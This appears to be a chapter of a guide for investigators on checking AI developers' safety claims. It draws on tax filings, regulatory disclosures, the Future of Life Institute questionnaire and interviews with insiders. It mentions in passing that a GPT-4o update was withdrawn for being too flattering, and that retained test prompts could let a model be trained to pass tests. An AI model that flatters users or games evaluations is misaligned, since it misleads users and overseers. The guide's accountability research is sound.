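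In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed all safety language from its mission statement. This can be checked by comparing two of OpenAI's tax returns. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 describes the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and adds the goal of developing and deploying "safe AI technology". In the 2024 return, which Altman signed in November 2025 under penalty of perjury, the entire mission is to ensure "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

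Fortune was therefore right about the mission statement, but OpenAI did not drop safety from the tax filing as a whole. Further down in the 2024 return, OpenAI lists grants for alignment research, papers on red-teaming, and a new Safety and Security Committee. It also repeats the missing phrase, explaining that it formed the committee in recognition of the importance of AI "that safely benefits humanity".

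The new wording also omits the phrase about financial return, which is at least as relevant to a company that was restructuring to suit investors. OpenAI's critics were already describing the mission in almost the same words in June 2025, so the shorter version was not written for the 2024 return. Fortune wrote that every earlier return had included the word "safely". Readers can check that claim against Willison's collection, since the 2023 return alone can't establish it.

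A tax return is weak evidence of a company's safety practices. OpenAI's return covers the nonprofit, which reported one employee and $7.6 million in grants for 2024, not the business that builds the models. Altman signed it more than ten months after the year ended. Most frontier developers are not nonprofits, so outsiders cannot read their tax returns.

### Filings for investors and state officials

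A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It may submit drafts in confidence, but has to publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts pitching to investors. Investors can sue over important misstatements or omissions, so the company has a reason to disclose facts it would otherwise leave out. Fear of lawsuits also leads companies to list almost everything that could go wrong, so a warning that a model might cause serious harm is poor evidence that the company has seen signs of it. Specific facts are more useful, such as who controls the board or which government investigations are under way.

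According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), investors need to know that a charity controls OpenAI's board and that courts can enforce its mission. If OpenAI goes public, an investigator might look for these disclosures in its filings. The commentary is an argument about what OpenAI should disclose and does not report findings from a filing.

Companies that stay private have to disclose less. They usually file a Form D when they raise money, but it gives little beyond the amount. Investment advisers file a Form ADV. *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a newsletter's investigation of a fund linked to OpenAI, relied on both, using public search tools such as the SEC's EDGAR. An investigator could use the same forms to find out whether a supposedly independent tester has financial ties to a developer.

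State officials can also extract promises. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in 2025, they secured 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed the agreements. The campaign considers the most important concession to be that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. Like a line in a safety framework, this is a commitment, but it is part of an agreement with state officials. It is still hard for outsiders to check whether the directors keep it, because they make those decisions in private.

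A letter to an official can be as one-sided as a press release. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports on a previously unpublicised letter in which OpenAI defended its restructuring plan. The company claimed that employees had backed Altman during the 2023 crisis because of its mission. Former staff disputed this and pointed to the employees' financial incentives.

### Replies to legislators and freedom-of-information requests

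Legislators can question companies that might ignore a researcher. On May 8, 2026, James Comer (2026), chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman to request documents and a briefing about conflicts of interest among OpenAI's directors and officers. The letter shows what the committee wanted to know, but it does not corroborate the committee's suspicions, because its footnotes rely on press reports. An investigator therefore needs the reply, which committees sometimes publish on their websites or in the hearing record. Written answers to follow-up questions may appear in that record months later. A private briefing may leave no public record.

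Freedom-of-information laws cover public bodies rather than companies, so investigators have to request the records that public bodies hold about a company. In 2023, TIME used such a request to obtain European Commission documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to soften parts of the EU's AI Act and had argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. This finding concerns what OpenAI wanted from regulators rather than how it tested its models.

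CAISI and UK AISI are the natural places to request records on the claim about independent experts. A good request names the model, the period and the type of document, such as emails that show when testers' access to GPT-5.5 began and ended. Officials can withhold trade secrets, other confidential business information and security material, so they are more likely to release dates than test results. American and British bodies nominally have 20 working days to answer, though American agencies often take far longer.

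### What four laws make companies disclose

Newer laws require disclosure from AI developers directly, but much of it goes to officials rather than the public.

| Law | Applies from | What the public can read | What goes to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | August 2, 2025; Commission can enforce from August 2, 2026 | A summary of the content used for training | Technical documentation on request; for the riskiest models, reports of serious incidents |
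| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | The safety framework, with reasons for material changes; a report with each new model | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of risk from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Safety framework and model reports, much as in California | Serious incidents, within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2028 at the earliest, for audits | Depends on how much of the audit comes out | An outside auditor examines large developers every year |

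SB 53 is the most useful of these so far. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies have to follow their own frameworks, the duty the Midas Project relied on in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. When they release a model, they also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. An investigator can compare the claim about independent experts with that disclosure. But the law sets no minimum for the evaluators' time or access, so a company might comply by writing a sentence or two.

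Companies may redact what they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The technical details an outsider would need to judge a test are among the most likely to be removed. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary, which will help show how often incidents happen but not which companies had them. SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers.

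In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish annual reports. In the EU, companies that signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI send the Commission's AI Office a framework and a detailed report on each of their riskiest models. They need to publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. An investigator who finds a thin system card should ask the company whether it gave the AI Office a fuller version.

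### The OpenAI Files as a compilation

*The OpenAI Files* (2025) attempts to bring together records like these for one company. The Midas Project and another watchdog group, the Tech Oversight Project, published it as a website on June 18, 2025. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project had been collecting public information for about a year and spent a month on the report, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025). The report has more than 10,000 words on OpenAI's restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest.

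The groups used over 200 sources, including corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and press reports. Nolan (2025) points out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of this material had already appeared in the media. The compilation made it easier to search and compare. For example, it sets OpenAI's 2019 promise to put its mission ahead of investors' returns beside its 2024 plan for a company that would balance the two, with a date and a link for each. It also offers the groups' "best guess" at Altman's investments, including companies that did business with OpenAI. That is new analysis, but because the groups call it a guess, it is not suitable to cite as a record.

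Readers can use the links to trace a quotation to its source. The site quotes Murati as saying "I don’t feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", with her name, her title and the date May 15, 2025. That is the date of an article in The Atlantic by Karen Hao, who, according to Nolan, reported that Murati had said this to staff in 2023. The quotation is therefore a journalist's account of a private conversation from about two years earlier. The site also quotes Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, as saying that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI". This comes from the same article, so both quotations depend on Hao's reporting. A third quotation, from the former safety lead Jan Leike, is more reliable because he posted it himself, although he then left for Anthropic, a competitor.

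Johnston told The Verge that this was "an archival project" and that readers should draw their own conclusions, but the groups had clearly reached conclusions themselves. In The Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the group's director accused Altman of repeatedly lying to board members and OpenAI of "putting lives at risk". The groups state that they received no funding or help from Musk or any OpenAI competitor, but do not name their funders in that statement. Even if the quotations are accurate, readers can expect the selection to favour criticism and will need to look elsewhere for what OpenAI did well.

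OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Fortune, so the public never got a point-by-point reply. Later that year, Johnston discussed OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics* (2025). A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, so lawsuits can force a company's critics, as well as the company, to disclose information.

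The site's account of the restructuring is out of date because it predates the concessions OpenAI made to the two attorneys general. The trial has since produced better evidence about Altman's management than the site could. Murati testified under oath in her deposition that she distrusted him, so nobody has to rely on a journalist's account of what she told staff. Her testimony still does not corroborate her complaint, because both accounts come from her.

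## Asking the companies by questionnaire

An investigator can use a questionnaire to ask about whatever the documents leave out, such as how long outside testers had access to a model, and can put the same question to every company. But companies don't have to reply, and outsiders often can't check their answers.

The Future of Life Institute publishes the full questions and answers from its AI Safety Index survey, so readers can see how well questionnaires work and where they fail.

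### The questionnaire

For the summer 2026 edition, the institute emailed its questions on April 20, about six weeks before it stopped collecting evidence. Each company got a link that its staff could share, so several people may have written one company's answers. Most questions were multiple choice, often with room for an explanation. Companies could skip any question they found difficult or inconvenient.

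| Block | Questions, by its heading | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing policies | 16 | Who can report what, to whom, and with what protection |
| External testing before release | 6 | Who tested, their ties to the company, access, time, freedom to publish |
| Internal deployment | 3 | Testing and safeguards before staff use a model widely |
| Safety practices, frameworks and teams | 9 | Changes after testing, emergency plans, staffing, progress on the framework |

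The question counts in the headings add up to 34, the number given in the instructions to companies, but the institute's method section gives 35. The block on external testing has seven questions, one more than its heading states. The institute added a question this year about testers' ties to the company and probably forgot to update the heading.

The institute planned to publish everything, so it asked companies not to send confidential information. This excludes some of the most useful evidence, such as contracts with testers, but lets anyone cite the answers and check them for mistakes. When the institute asked whether companies had released the same version of the model they last tested, the answer printed under OpenAI's name was about Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone seems to have pasted in Google DeepMind's answer, so readers can't tell what OpenAI said. The institute also writes in its summary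 that only OpenAI disclosed whether external tests came before or after broad internal use, but the appendix includes Meta's answer too. Citing the appendix is therefore safer than citing the summary, and it is also safer to ask the company to confirm any answer that matters.

### Who answered

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Answered | Answered |
| Google DeepMind | Answered | Answered |
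| OpenAI | Answered | Answered |
| Z.ai | Answered | Answered |
| xAI | Answered | Did not answer |
| Meta | Did not answer | Answered |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not answer | Did not answer |
| DeepSeek | Did not answer | Did not answer |
| Mistral | Not in the index | Did not answer |

Five of eight companies answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire in winter 2025, and five of nine did in summer 2026. The summer edition is still the latest on the institute's home page.

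In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute publicly urged Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete the survey. Of the three, only Meta did so the next time. Public pressure may have helped persuade Meta, but the company had also changed its AI leadership in the meantime.

A company counts as having answered even if it left most of a block of questions blank. OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered all seven questions on external testing, Meta answered three, and Anthropic answered two. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered only one because it said it had commissioned no external tests before release, which allowed it to skip the rest.

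### What the companies admitted

Admissions such as Z.ai's "no" are the most useful answers, since a company has little reason to invent them. Without that answer, an investigator could only have reported finding no public mention of external tests, which is all the institute could say about DeepSeek's V4. Six months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had credited Z.ai with letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored. Both can be true if those evaluators tested another model, or tested one after its release.

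The institute also asked whether the company had a written policy requiring it to tell outside authorities if a model was too dangerous to release under the company's own framework. OpenAI answered that it had no such policy. This would have been hard to establish from documents, because companies rarely disclose which policies they lack.

OpenAI also said that it had not fine-tuned GPT-5.5 to excel at specific dangerous tasks, a test of how bad the worst case could be. It argued that testing a "helpful-only" version was enough for a model whose weights it does not release. Readers can now judge that argument, which is reasonable as long as nobody steals the weights.

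Meta said that it has a whistleblowing policy covering staff who work on frontier AI, but that it publishes only a summary. The institute had asked companies that didn't publish their full policy to explain why. Meta replied that all its personnel could read the policy, which doesn't explain why it withholds the full text from the public.

### The answers about outside testers

The questions on external testing are the most relevant to the claim that independent experts had enough time and access. Here are the answers to five of them from the four companies that reported any external tests.

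| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' ties to the company | Lists of testers without each kind of tie | Pays testers; says it checks their independence | No answer | No answer |
| Longest continuous access | More than two weeks | More than two weeks | No answer | No answer |
| Who may publish the findings | Depends on the tester and the test | Company wrote its own summary | No answer | Tester, after company review; company also wrote a summary |
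| Limits on the number of queries | Higher than for the public, but capped | Higher than for the public, but capped | Higher than for the public, but capped | No answer |
| Whether the company keeps records of the tests | Not if the tester asks and it is feasible | No | No answer | No answer |

The block opens by asking whether the company commissioned "independent" organisations, which the institute defines as having no financial or governance ties to the company. All four companies said yes, but Google DeepMind added that it pays its testers, and OpenAI did not rule out financial ties with all of its testers. An investigator who quoted only the "yes" would credit both companies with more independent testing than they claimed.

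The new question separates financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependency. OpenAI said that CAISI, UK AISI and METR had none of these. It said that Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular had no governance ties, but left them out of its statements on financial ties and commercial dependency. It did not mention Gray Swan or FAR.AI in its answer, although it had named both as testers. An investigator can use these omissions to decide which testers to ask about financial ties, though they don't prove that such ties exist. METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, so the only direct testers that OpenAI said had none of the three ties were CAISI and UK AISI, both government institutes.

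Payment does not necessarily corrupt a test, but a tester may go easy on a client because it wants to be hired again, even if its payment doesn't depend on the result. According to the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet, OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. Google DeepMind says much the same about its payments, but neither company says how much it pays.

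On the question about publication, OpenAI ticked five of the seven options. The most generous was that testers may publish without its approval once the model is out. OpenAI explained that this applies only to tests run on the released model, and that testers need its approval to publish results from before the release. That option is therefore irrelevant to the claim, which is about testing before release. No company said it had promised in advance to publish a tester's own report without redactions.

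The question about records matters because a company that kept testers' prompts could train its next model to pass the same tests. Google DeepMind says it does not keep them, though testers sometimes agree to share their prompts so that the company can assess and reduce a risk.

A survey should not replace desk research, because a company's answers can leave out some of its testing, as Anthropic's did. Anthropic named only one tester, UK AISI, and one subject, cybersecurity, and linked to its system cards. The institute found in those cards that UK AISI had also tested Claude Opus 4.7 for behaviour relevant to misalignment, with full access to the model's chain of thought.

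### How the form shapes the answers

Multiple-choice questions make companies easy to compare, but a company can tick a box without giving any evidence. The institute asked which parts of an emergency response each company had in place. Z.ai ticked all five, including a live drill in the past year and a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. OpenAI ticked none and described its arrangements in prose, noting that it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o last year because the model had become too flattering. Z.ai's answer looks better in a table, but outsiders can check that OpenAI's withdrawal happened.

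A company's written explanation can also narrow the answer it ticked. OpenAI chose the highest option, "Full", when asked whether its policy protects staff who go to regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. In a note, it said that the policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce laws, and did not mention journalists. It also told the institute that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures. An investigator should therefore cite the note along with the ticked answer, and compare both with OpenAI's published policy.

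Boxes that a company leaves empty can be just as informative. OpenAI did not tick "former employees" in the list of people its policy protects from retaliation, or misleading statements about AI capabilities in the list of concerns the policy explicitly covers. The law or another policy may still cover both, so the empty boxes justify a follow-up question but don't show that protection is missing.

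When a question is open-ended, companies can answer an easier one instead. The institute asked for the approximate number of technical staff on each safety team. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or research areas but gave no numbers, while Z.ai answered "10+".

In the whistleblowing block, Z.ai and Google DeepMind chose a new option, "No changes since last year", and skipped all the other questions. This option saves work and may persuade a busy company to respond at all. But readers have to find the earlier answers, and any gaps in those answers remain. It would be better to send each company its old answers and ask it to confirm or correct them one by one.

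Companies knew that the institute would publish whatever they wrote, so lawyers probably read many of the answers first. When the institute asked which forms of retaliation OpenAI's policy explicitly prohibits, OpenAI objected to the wording and replied that the law already treats dismissal, demotion and pay cuts as retaliation. That may be true, but the question was about the text of the policy. Google DeepMind was similarly careful when asked whether a policy requires it to notify authorities. It quoted its framework, which says the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments where this would help safety, so the answer is probably no. Legal review can still help an investigator, because a company will find it hard to disown an answer its lawyers approved.

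### Rewriting a weak question

The question about the longest continuous access had five possible answers: more than five weeks, more than three, more than two, more than one, or less than one week.

The question covers only the tester who was given the most time, and it doesn't separate time with the final model from time with an early checkpoint. The answer ranges are also so wide that outsiders would struggle to prove an answer wrong.

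It was also unclear which model the question covered, because the institute asked about each company's most capable public model, but the list printed above the question named older ones, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said which newer models they meant. Z.ai didn't specify a model, so its "no" could refer to GLM-4.6, which was on the list, or to GLM-5, which the institute was grading.

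A better version would be:

> For each outside organisation that tested GPT-5.5 before its public release, please give:
>
> 1. its name;
> 2. the dates its working access began and ended;
> 3. the date it first had the version you released, or "never";
> 4. any days between the start and end dates when it had no access;
> 5. whether we may ask it to confirm these dates.
>
> If you will not answer a part, please write "declined". If you do not know, please write "not known".

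An investigator could check these dates by asking the testers, reading their reports, or, for CAISI and UK AISI, filing a freedom-of-information request, so a company would take some risk by answering falsely. The last two lines matter because a blank can mean that the company refused, did not know, or missed the question.

Fewer companies may answer the new version because it takes more work and some testers have agreed to keep their terms confidential. An investigator could reduce the work by asking about one model and dropping questions that public documents already answer. Exact dates would not show that the testers had enough time, so the investigator also needs to ask the testers what they had to leave out.

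### Other ways of asking

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has used both public searches and company reports. For the first edition, in October 2023, researchers searched for public information on ten developers and scored each on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses the wages it pays for data labour. The average score was 37. Six months later, for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 14 developers submitted reports on the same indicators, some of which may have contained facts they had never published, and the average rose to 58. The researchers had changed both the method and the list of companies, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects greater transparency.

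The latest edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers 13 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The researchers also revised the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. Stanford (2025) announced that transparency had declined since 2024. That may well be right, but a lower average would not be enough to show it, because the harder test and the new companies could lower the average even if no company had become more secretive.

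Any index that relies on reports from companies needs a plan for those that don't send one. Researchers can use the 2023 method, searching the public record themselves and giving no credit for what they can't find. This is fair in an index that, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), exists specifically to measure transparency, because a company isn't being transparent about a fact that outsiders can't find. The method would be unfair as a measure of what companies do, since a company may run tests that it never mentions.

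Governments can also ask companies about their practices. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, runs the Hiroshima AI Process, which includes a code of conduct for AI developers and a voluntary framework for reporting on it. In September 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, published an analysis of the responses. The Future of Life Institute describes the analysis as one of the first comparative views of how companies govern and manage risk, and uses participation in the G7 process as one of its own indicators. Companies may be more willing to answer governments than a nonprofit that will grade them. But the reports are still the companies' own accounts, and companies can choose not to submit one.

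### What a company's silence shows

When a company doesn't answer a questionnaire, an investigator learns little about its safety practices, only that it chose not to give this information to these people by this date. The company may have bad answers to hide, nobody with time to fill in the form, or lawyers who advise against any voluntary statement.

A company may also distrust the organization sending the questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company that opposes such a ban could reasonably see the institute as an opponent.

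The institute suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things of them. This may also help explain why Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek didn't answer the questionnaire, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Z.ai operates under the same regulators and answered both times.

xAI's silence is more informative than theirs because it had answered before. Something changed between the two surveys, and an investigator should ask xAI what it was. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which could explain the missing answers, but the missing answers are not further evidence for it.

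The best argument for counting non-response against a company is that companies could otherwise get a better grade by staying silent. Z.ai admitted that it had commissioned no external tests and got an F for risk assessment. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral said nothing and also got an F. If the institute had given silent companies the benefit of the doubt, Z.ai would have done better by not answering. Taking part also required little effort for companies of this size, since they had six weeks and could skip any questions they liked.

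On the other hand, penalizing companies that don't take part in the survey rewards co-operation with one nonprofit, which isn't the same as safety. It can also count non-participation twice, because the institute has an indicator for taking part, and a company that doesn't take part also has less evidence under other indicators. If the six domains had equal weight, and so did the indicators within each domain, the survey indicator would make up one-sixtieth of the overall score, far too little to explain why xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 on a scale that goes up to 4.3. The indirect effect could be larger, but outsiders can't measure it because the expert reviewers choose their own weights.

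The fairest approach is to count a company's non-response once, as a lack of transparency, and to judge everything else on the public record. The published entry should give the date of the request, the number of reminders, and any reason the company gave for declining.

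## Finding and interviewing current and former employees

When a company leaves a survey question blank, some of its staff still know the answer. They may also know things that no survey covers, such as whether anyone argued for delaying a release. But the people who agree to talk aren't a representative sample of those who know, and each of them saw only part of what happened.

### Listing who could know

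An investigator should list possible sources before contacting anyone, because a list built from the first source's suggestions will mostly contain that source's friends. Research papers and system cards name authors and outside testers. Professional profiles and farewell posts show who has left and when. The list should include contractors too. For a 2025 story about sexual content in xAI's Grok, Business Insider spoke to more than 30 current and former annotation workers, who label and review training material, according to *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases by the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

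For the claim that independent experts had enough time and access to test a model, the list might look like this.

| Person | Can probably say | Probably can't say |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tester | Days of access, version, limits on use | What other testers got; what the company did with the findings |
| Evaluation staff | When each tester got access, and to which checkpoint | Contract terms; what executives decided |
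| Legal or partnerships staff | Fees, confidentiality, rights to publish | Whether the access worked in practice |
| Release manager | When the company set the launch date, and who could move it | How good the tests were |
| Contract red-teamer | Their own hours and instructions | Who else tested the model |
| Board member | What executives told the board | Whether it was true |

Nobody in the table knows enough to settle the whole claim, partly because teams specialise and partly because companies want knowledge divided. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its internal secrecy. While OpenAI was developing o1, staff could discuss the model in shared offices only with colleagues whom the company had admitted to the project. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied nuclear weapons scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, described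 a stricter arrangement there, in which staff learned only what their own work required.

Because of these compartments, an insider's statement that something happened usually deserves more weight than a statement that it didn't. An engineer who says she set up an account for an outside tester is describing her own work. If she says that nobody outside the company tested the model, she may only mean that nobody told her about any outside testing. An investigator can find out by asking whether she would have known if it had happened.

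### Making contact

In her 1972 essay "Up the Anthropologist", Laura Nader urged anthropologists to study powerful institutions as well as poor communities. She answered the usual objection, that powerful people are busy, scattered and unwilling to be studied, by pointing out that anthropologists had overcome problems of access elsewhere. She expected them to rely less on living among their subjects and more on interviews and documents, including an institution's own publicity.

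Gusterson could not enter the classified parts of the Livermore laboratory, so he lived in the town and met weapons scientists through churches, clubs and interviews at home. He later called this method "polymorphous engagement", which means meeting people in many separate settings and collecting whatever evidence is available in each. For someone studying an AI company, those settings might include conferences, alumni groups and online forums. A person chatting at a party hasn't agreed to an interview, though, so the investigator has to explain the project before asking questions for it.

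A first message should go to a private account and give the investigator's name, the subject, who is paying for the work and how long a conversation would take. An open invitation can reach people who aren't on the list. In *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, Perrigo (2024) gave his contact details for Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and asked staff with concerns to write to him. This takes little effort, but staff without concerns have no reason to reply.

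### Agreeing terms

Before the person says anything of substance, both sides should agree on how the investigator may use it.

| Term | What the investigator may do |
|---|---|
| On the record | Publish and quote what the person says, with their name |
| On background | Publish and quote it, but identify the person only by an agreed description |
| Deep background | Publish the information without attributing it to any source |
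| Off the record | Not publish it |

Journalists don't all use terms like "off the record" in the same way, and an engineer may never have needed them. Some investigators think they may take an off-the-record fact to someone else for confirmation, while others think that breaks the agreement. It is safer to say in plain words what will happen: "I will quote you, but I'll call you a person who worked on the evaluation. I won't tell my editor your name unless you agree." The agreement covers only what is said after it is made. Someone who has spoken on the record can't normally withdraw what they said, though a decent investigator might make an exception for a person who didn't understand the rules.

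A source who speaks on background may still agree to be quoted by name on some points. At the end of the conversation, the investigator can read back two or three useful sentences and ask to attribute them by name.

The description agreed with a source should show how the source knows the information. The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of OpenAI reported that Fidji Simo, a senior executive at the company, had privately said she thought Altman might eventually step down. It attributed this to "a person briefed on a recent discussion", as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026). A careful reader can tell from this wording that the source may not have been present at the discussion. "A person familiar with the matter" would have hidden that. But every extra detail makes the source easier to identify, so the source has to approve the description.

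### Asking the questions

Opinions should come last. Someone who begins by saying that the tests were rushed will tend to remember events that fit, and "rushed" could mean two days or two months. A short list of questions for a member of an evaluation team might be:

An interviewer can ask current and former employees what their job was while outside organisations were testing the model, what they saw or did themselves and on what dates, and what they heard from other people and from whom. The interviewer can also ask whether an email, calendar entry or message would show the dates, and who saw the same events and would describe them differently.

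The fourth question can lead to a document, which is much harder for a company to deny than an employee's memory. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta policy of about 200 pages that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. AIWI attributes the disclosure to an anonymous Meta employee. Meta could have disputed one employee's recollection, but because Reuters had the text, Meta confirmed that the document existed and revised it. An investigator should ask whether a document exists before asking for a copy, since handing one over may break a contract or a law.

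Interviewees often find the last question, who would disagree with them, the hardest. A good answer gives the investigator the name of someone outside the interviewee's circle. An interviewee who can't imagine anyone disagreeing may have heard only one side of the argument at work.

### Current and former staff

| | Current staff | Former staff |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Know about the models in development now | Know what happened until they left, and forget some of it |
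| Freedom to speak | Could lose their job; the company may hunt for leakers | No job to lose, but a secrecy contract may still bind them |
| Motive | Pay, shares and loyalty favour silence; losing an internal argument favours talking | May have a grievance or a job with a competitor; may still own shares |
| Access | Can look up a date or ask a colleague | Depend on memory and whatever they lawfully kept |

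Former staff are easier to find and quote than current staff, so published accounts rely heavily on them. As a result, the best-documented events are often old. Much of what former OpenAI leaders have said about Altman concerns 2023 or earlier, and it reveals little about how the company tested GPT-5.5 in 2026.

An investigator can reduce doubts about motive by asking when the person first made the complaint. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that two of the people behind memos critical of Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, later founded their own AI companies. They now gain if customers and recruits distrust OpenAI. But a company that did not yet exist can't have influenced a note its founder wrote while still at OpenAI, although rivalry might explain why someone releases the note years later.

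People also disagree about what keeps insiders quiet. AIWI stresses fear of retaliation. Jeremie Harris, whose firm interviewed lab staff for the US government, told Perrigo that many expected to lose their influence over decisions if they went public. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow blames "a lot of cowardice" among people with money and famous friends, who he thinks risk far less than the whistleblowers he has met on national security stories. He is probably right about some executives, but his criticism applies poorly to contract annotators.

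### What AIWI's collection contains

AIWI says it tracked 30 selected anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, of which 16 related to AI safety. For each of those 16, it describes the number and type of people behind the case and what followed. Seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. AIWI says the groups ranged from one person to more than 30.

The heading "anonymous" covers several kinds of source.

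- Three cases rest largely on government staff. The sources on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic were six people who included senior officials, a former Pentagon contracting official criticised the military's contract with xAI, and federal employees described the use of Grok to monitor their messages.
- The case about OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics rests mainly on people who gave their names, including the critics themselves and Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI and objected in public.
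- The case about Altman's alleged lies to the board draws on more than 250 interviews, some of them with named people, by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, who wrote a book about him. This is a reporter's research rather than a disclosure by a group of insiders, which may be why AIWI's upper figure is 30.

The term "AI safety" is just as broad. One case is about delays in raising money for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and another is about whether OpenAI held back research on job losses. Only about half of the 16 cases involve people inside a developer describing how it handled safety. These include the Meta policy, the annotators' accounts of Grok, and former staff's claim that xAI's safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025.

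AIWI also writes that anonymous disclosures in one year outnumbered all the named cases it had found over nearly a decade. The comparison is unfair because reporters quote unnamed staff every week, while employees rarely go public under their own names, and AIWI gives no count of anonymous cases from earlier years. Google DeepMind's absence from the 16 doesn't mean that its staff had nothing to report, since they may be more discreet or have fewer contacts in the press.

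The claim that disclosures had consequences is solid for Meta but doubtful for xAI. Meta confirmed the document and changed it, so the sequence is clear. AIWI lists a French police raid on xAI's offices as a consequence of anonymous disclosures, noting that it came days after the Washington Post quoted former employees in February 2026. But AIWI also credits a September 2025 Business Insider story with triggering a criminal investigation in France. If that is right, the investigation was already under way when the Post published, and the Post's story may have had no effect.

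In other cases AIWI lists events that followed a disclosure but may not have resulted from it. After anonymous engineers described problems with Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, it records a fall in Meta's share price, the hiring of a new AI chief and about 600 layoffs. A disappointing model could explain all of these without any leak. AIWI also writes that METR "corroborated" the Financial Times report on testing time at OpenAI, which is a stronger claim than METR made. AIWI supports whistleblowers and argues for laws to protect them, so it has an interest in showing that disclosures work. The collection is useful for finding stories, but each consequence it lists needs a separate check.

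### How Farrow and Marantz investigated OpenAI

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spent 18 months on "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", a New Yorker article of more than 16,000 words. They started with the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. The board had said only that he was not "consistently candid", and outsiders had been guessing at its reasons since.

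The two reporters interviewed more than 100 people. Farrow told The Verge that they had deliberately understated the number, which was well above that. People were very wary of being quoted at first, but by the end several were speaking openly, including Sue Yoon, a former board member, who used the word "fecklessness" on the record. Farrow thinks attitudes to Altman had changed in the meantime, so it helped that the project took a long time.

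They also collected documents. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* describes about 70 pages of memos that Sutskever compiled in autumn 2023 from Slack messages and personnel records. It also quotes Farrow as saying he had obtained more than 200 pages of documents "related to a close colleague". The memos date from before the firing, so they don't depend on later memories, but Sutskever was building a case, and a reader would want to know which messages he left out. The original messages in a file like this are stronger evidence than the compiler's comments on them.

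Altman spoke with the reporters. David Remnick, the magazine's editor, mentioned six conversations, and Farrow said there were more than a dozen by the end of fact-checking. Farrow says Altman persuaded him that some material would be sensational, so he left it out, even where it might be true. The reporters also interviewed Altman's defenders and included their views.

The reporters spent months investigating lurid claims about Altman's private life that his rivals were spreading. Farrow received calls from officials, investors and competitors, and saw dossiers from intermediaries of Elon Musk, some of whom Musk was paying. Senior people in Silicon Valley repeated one claim to him as common knowledge. The reporters would have believed it if they had relied on how many people repeated it, but they found no evidence for it and said so in print.

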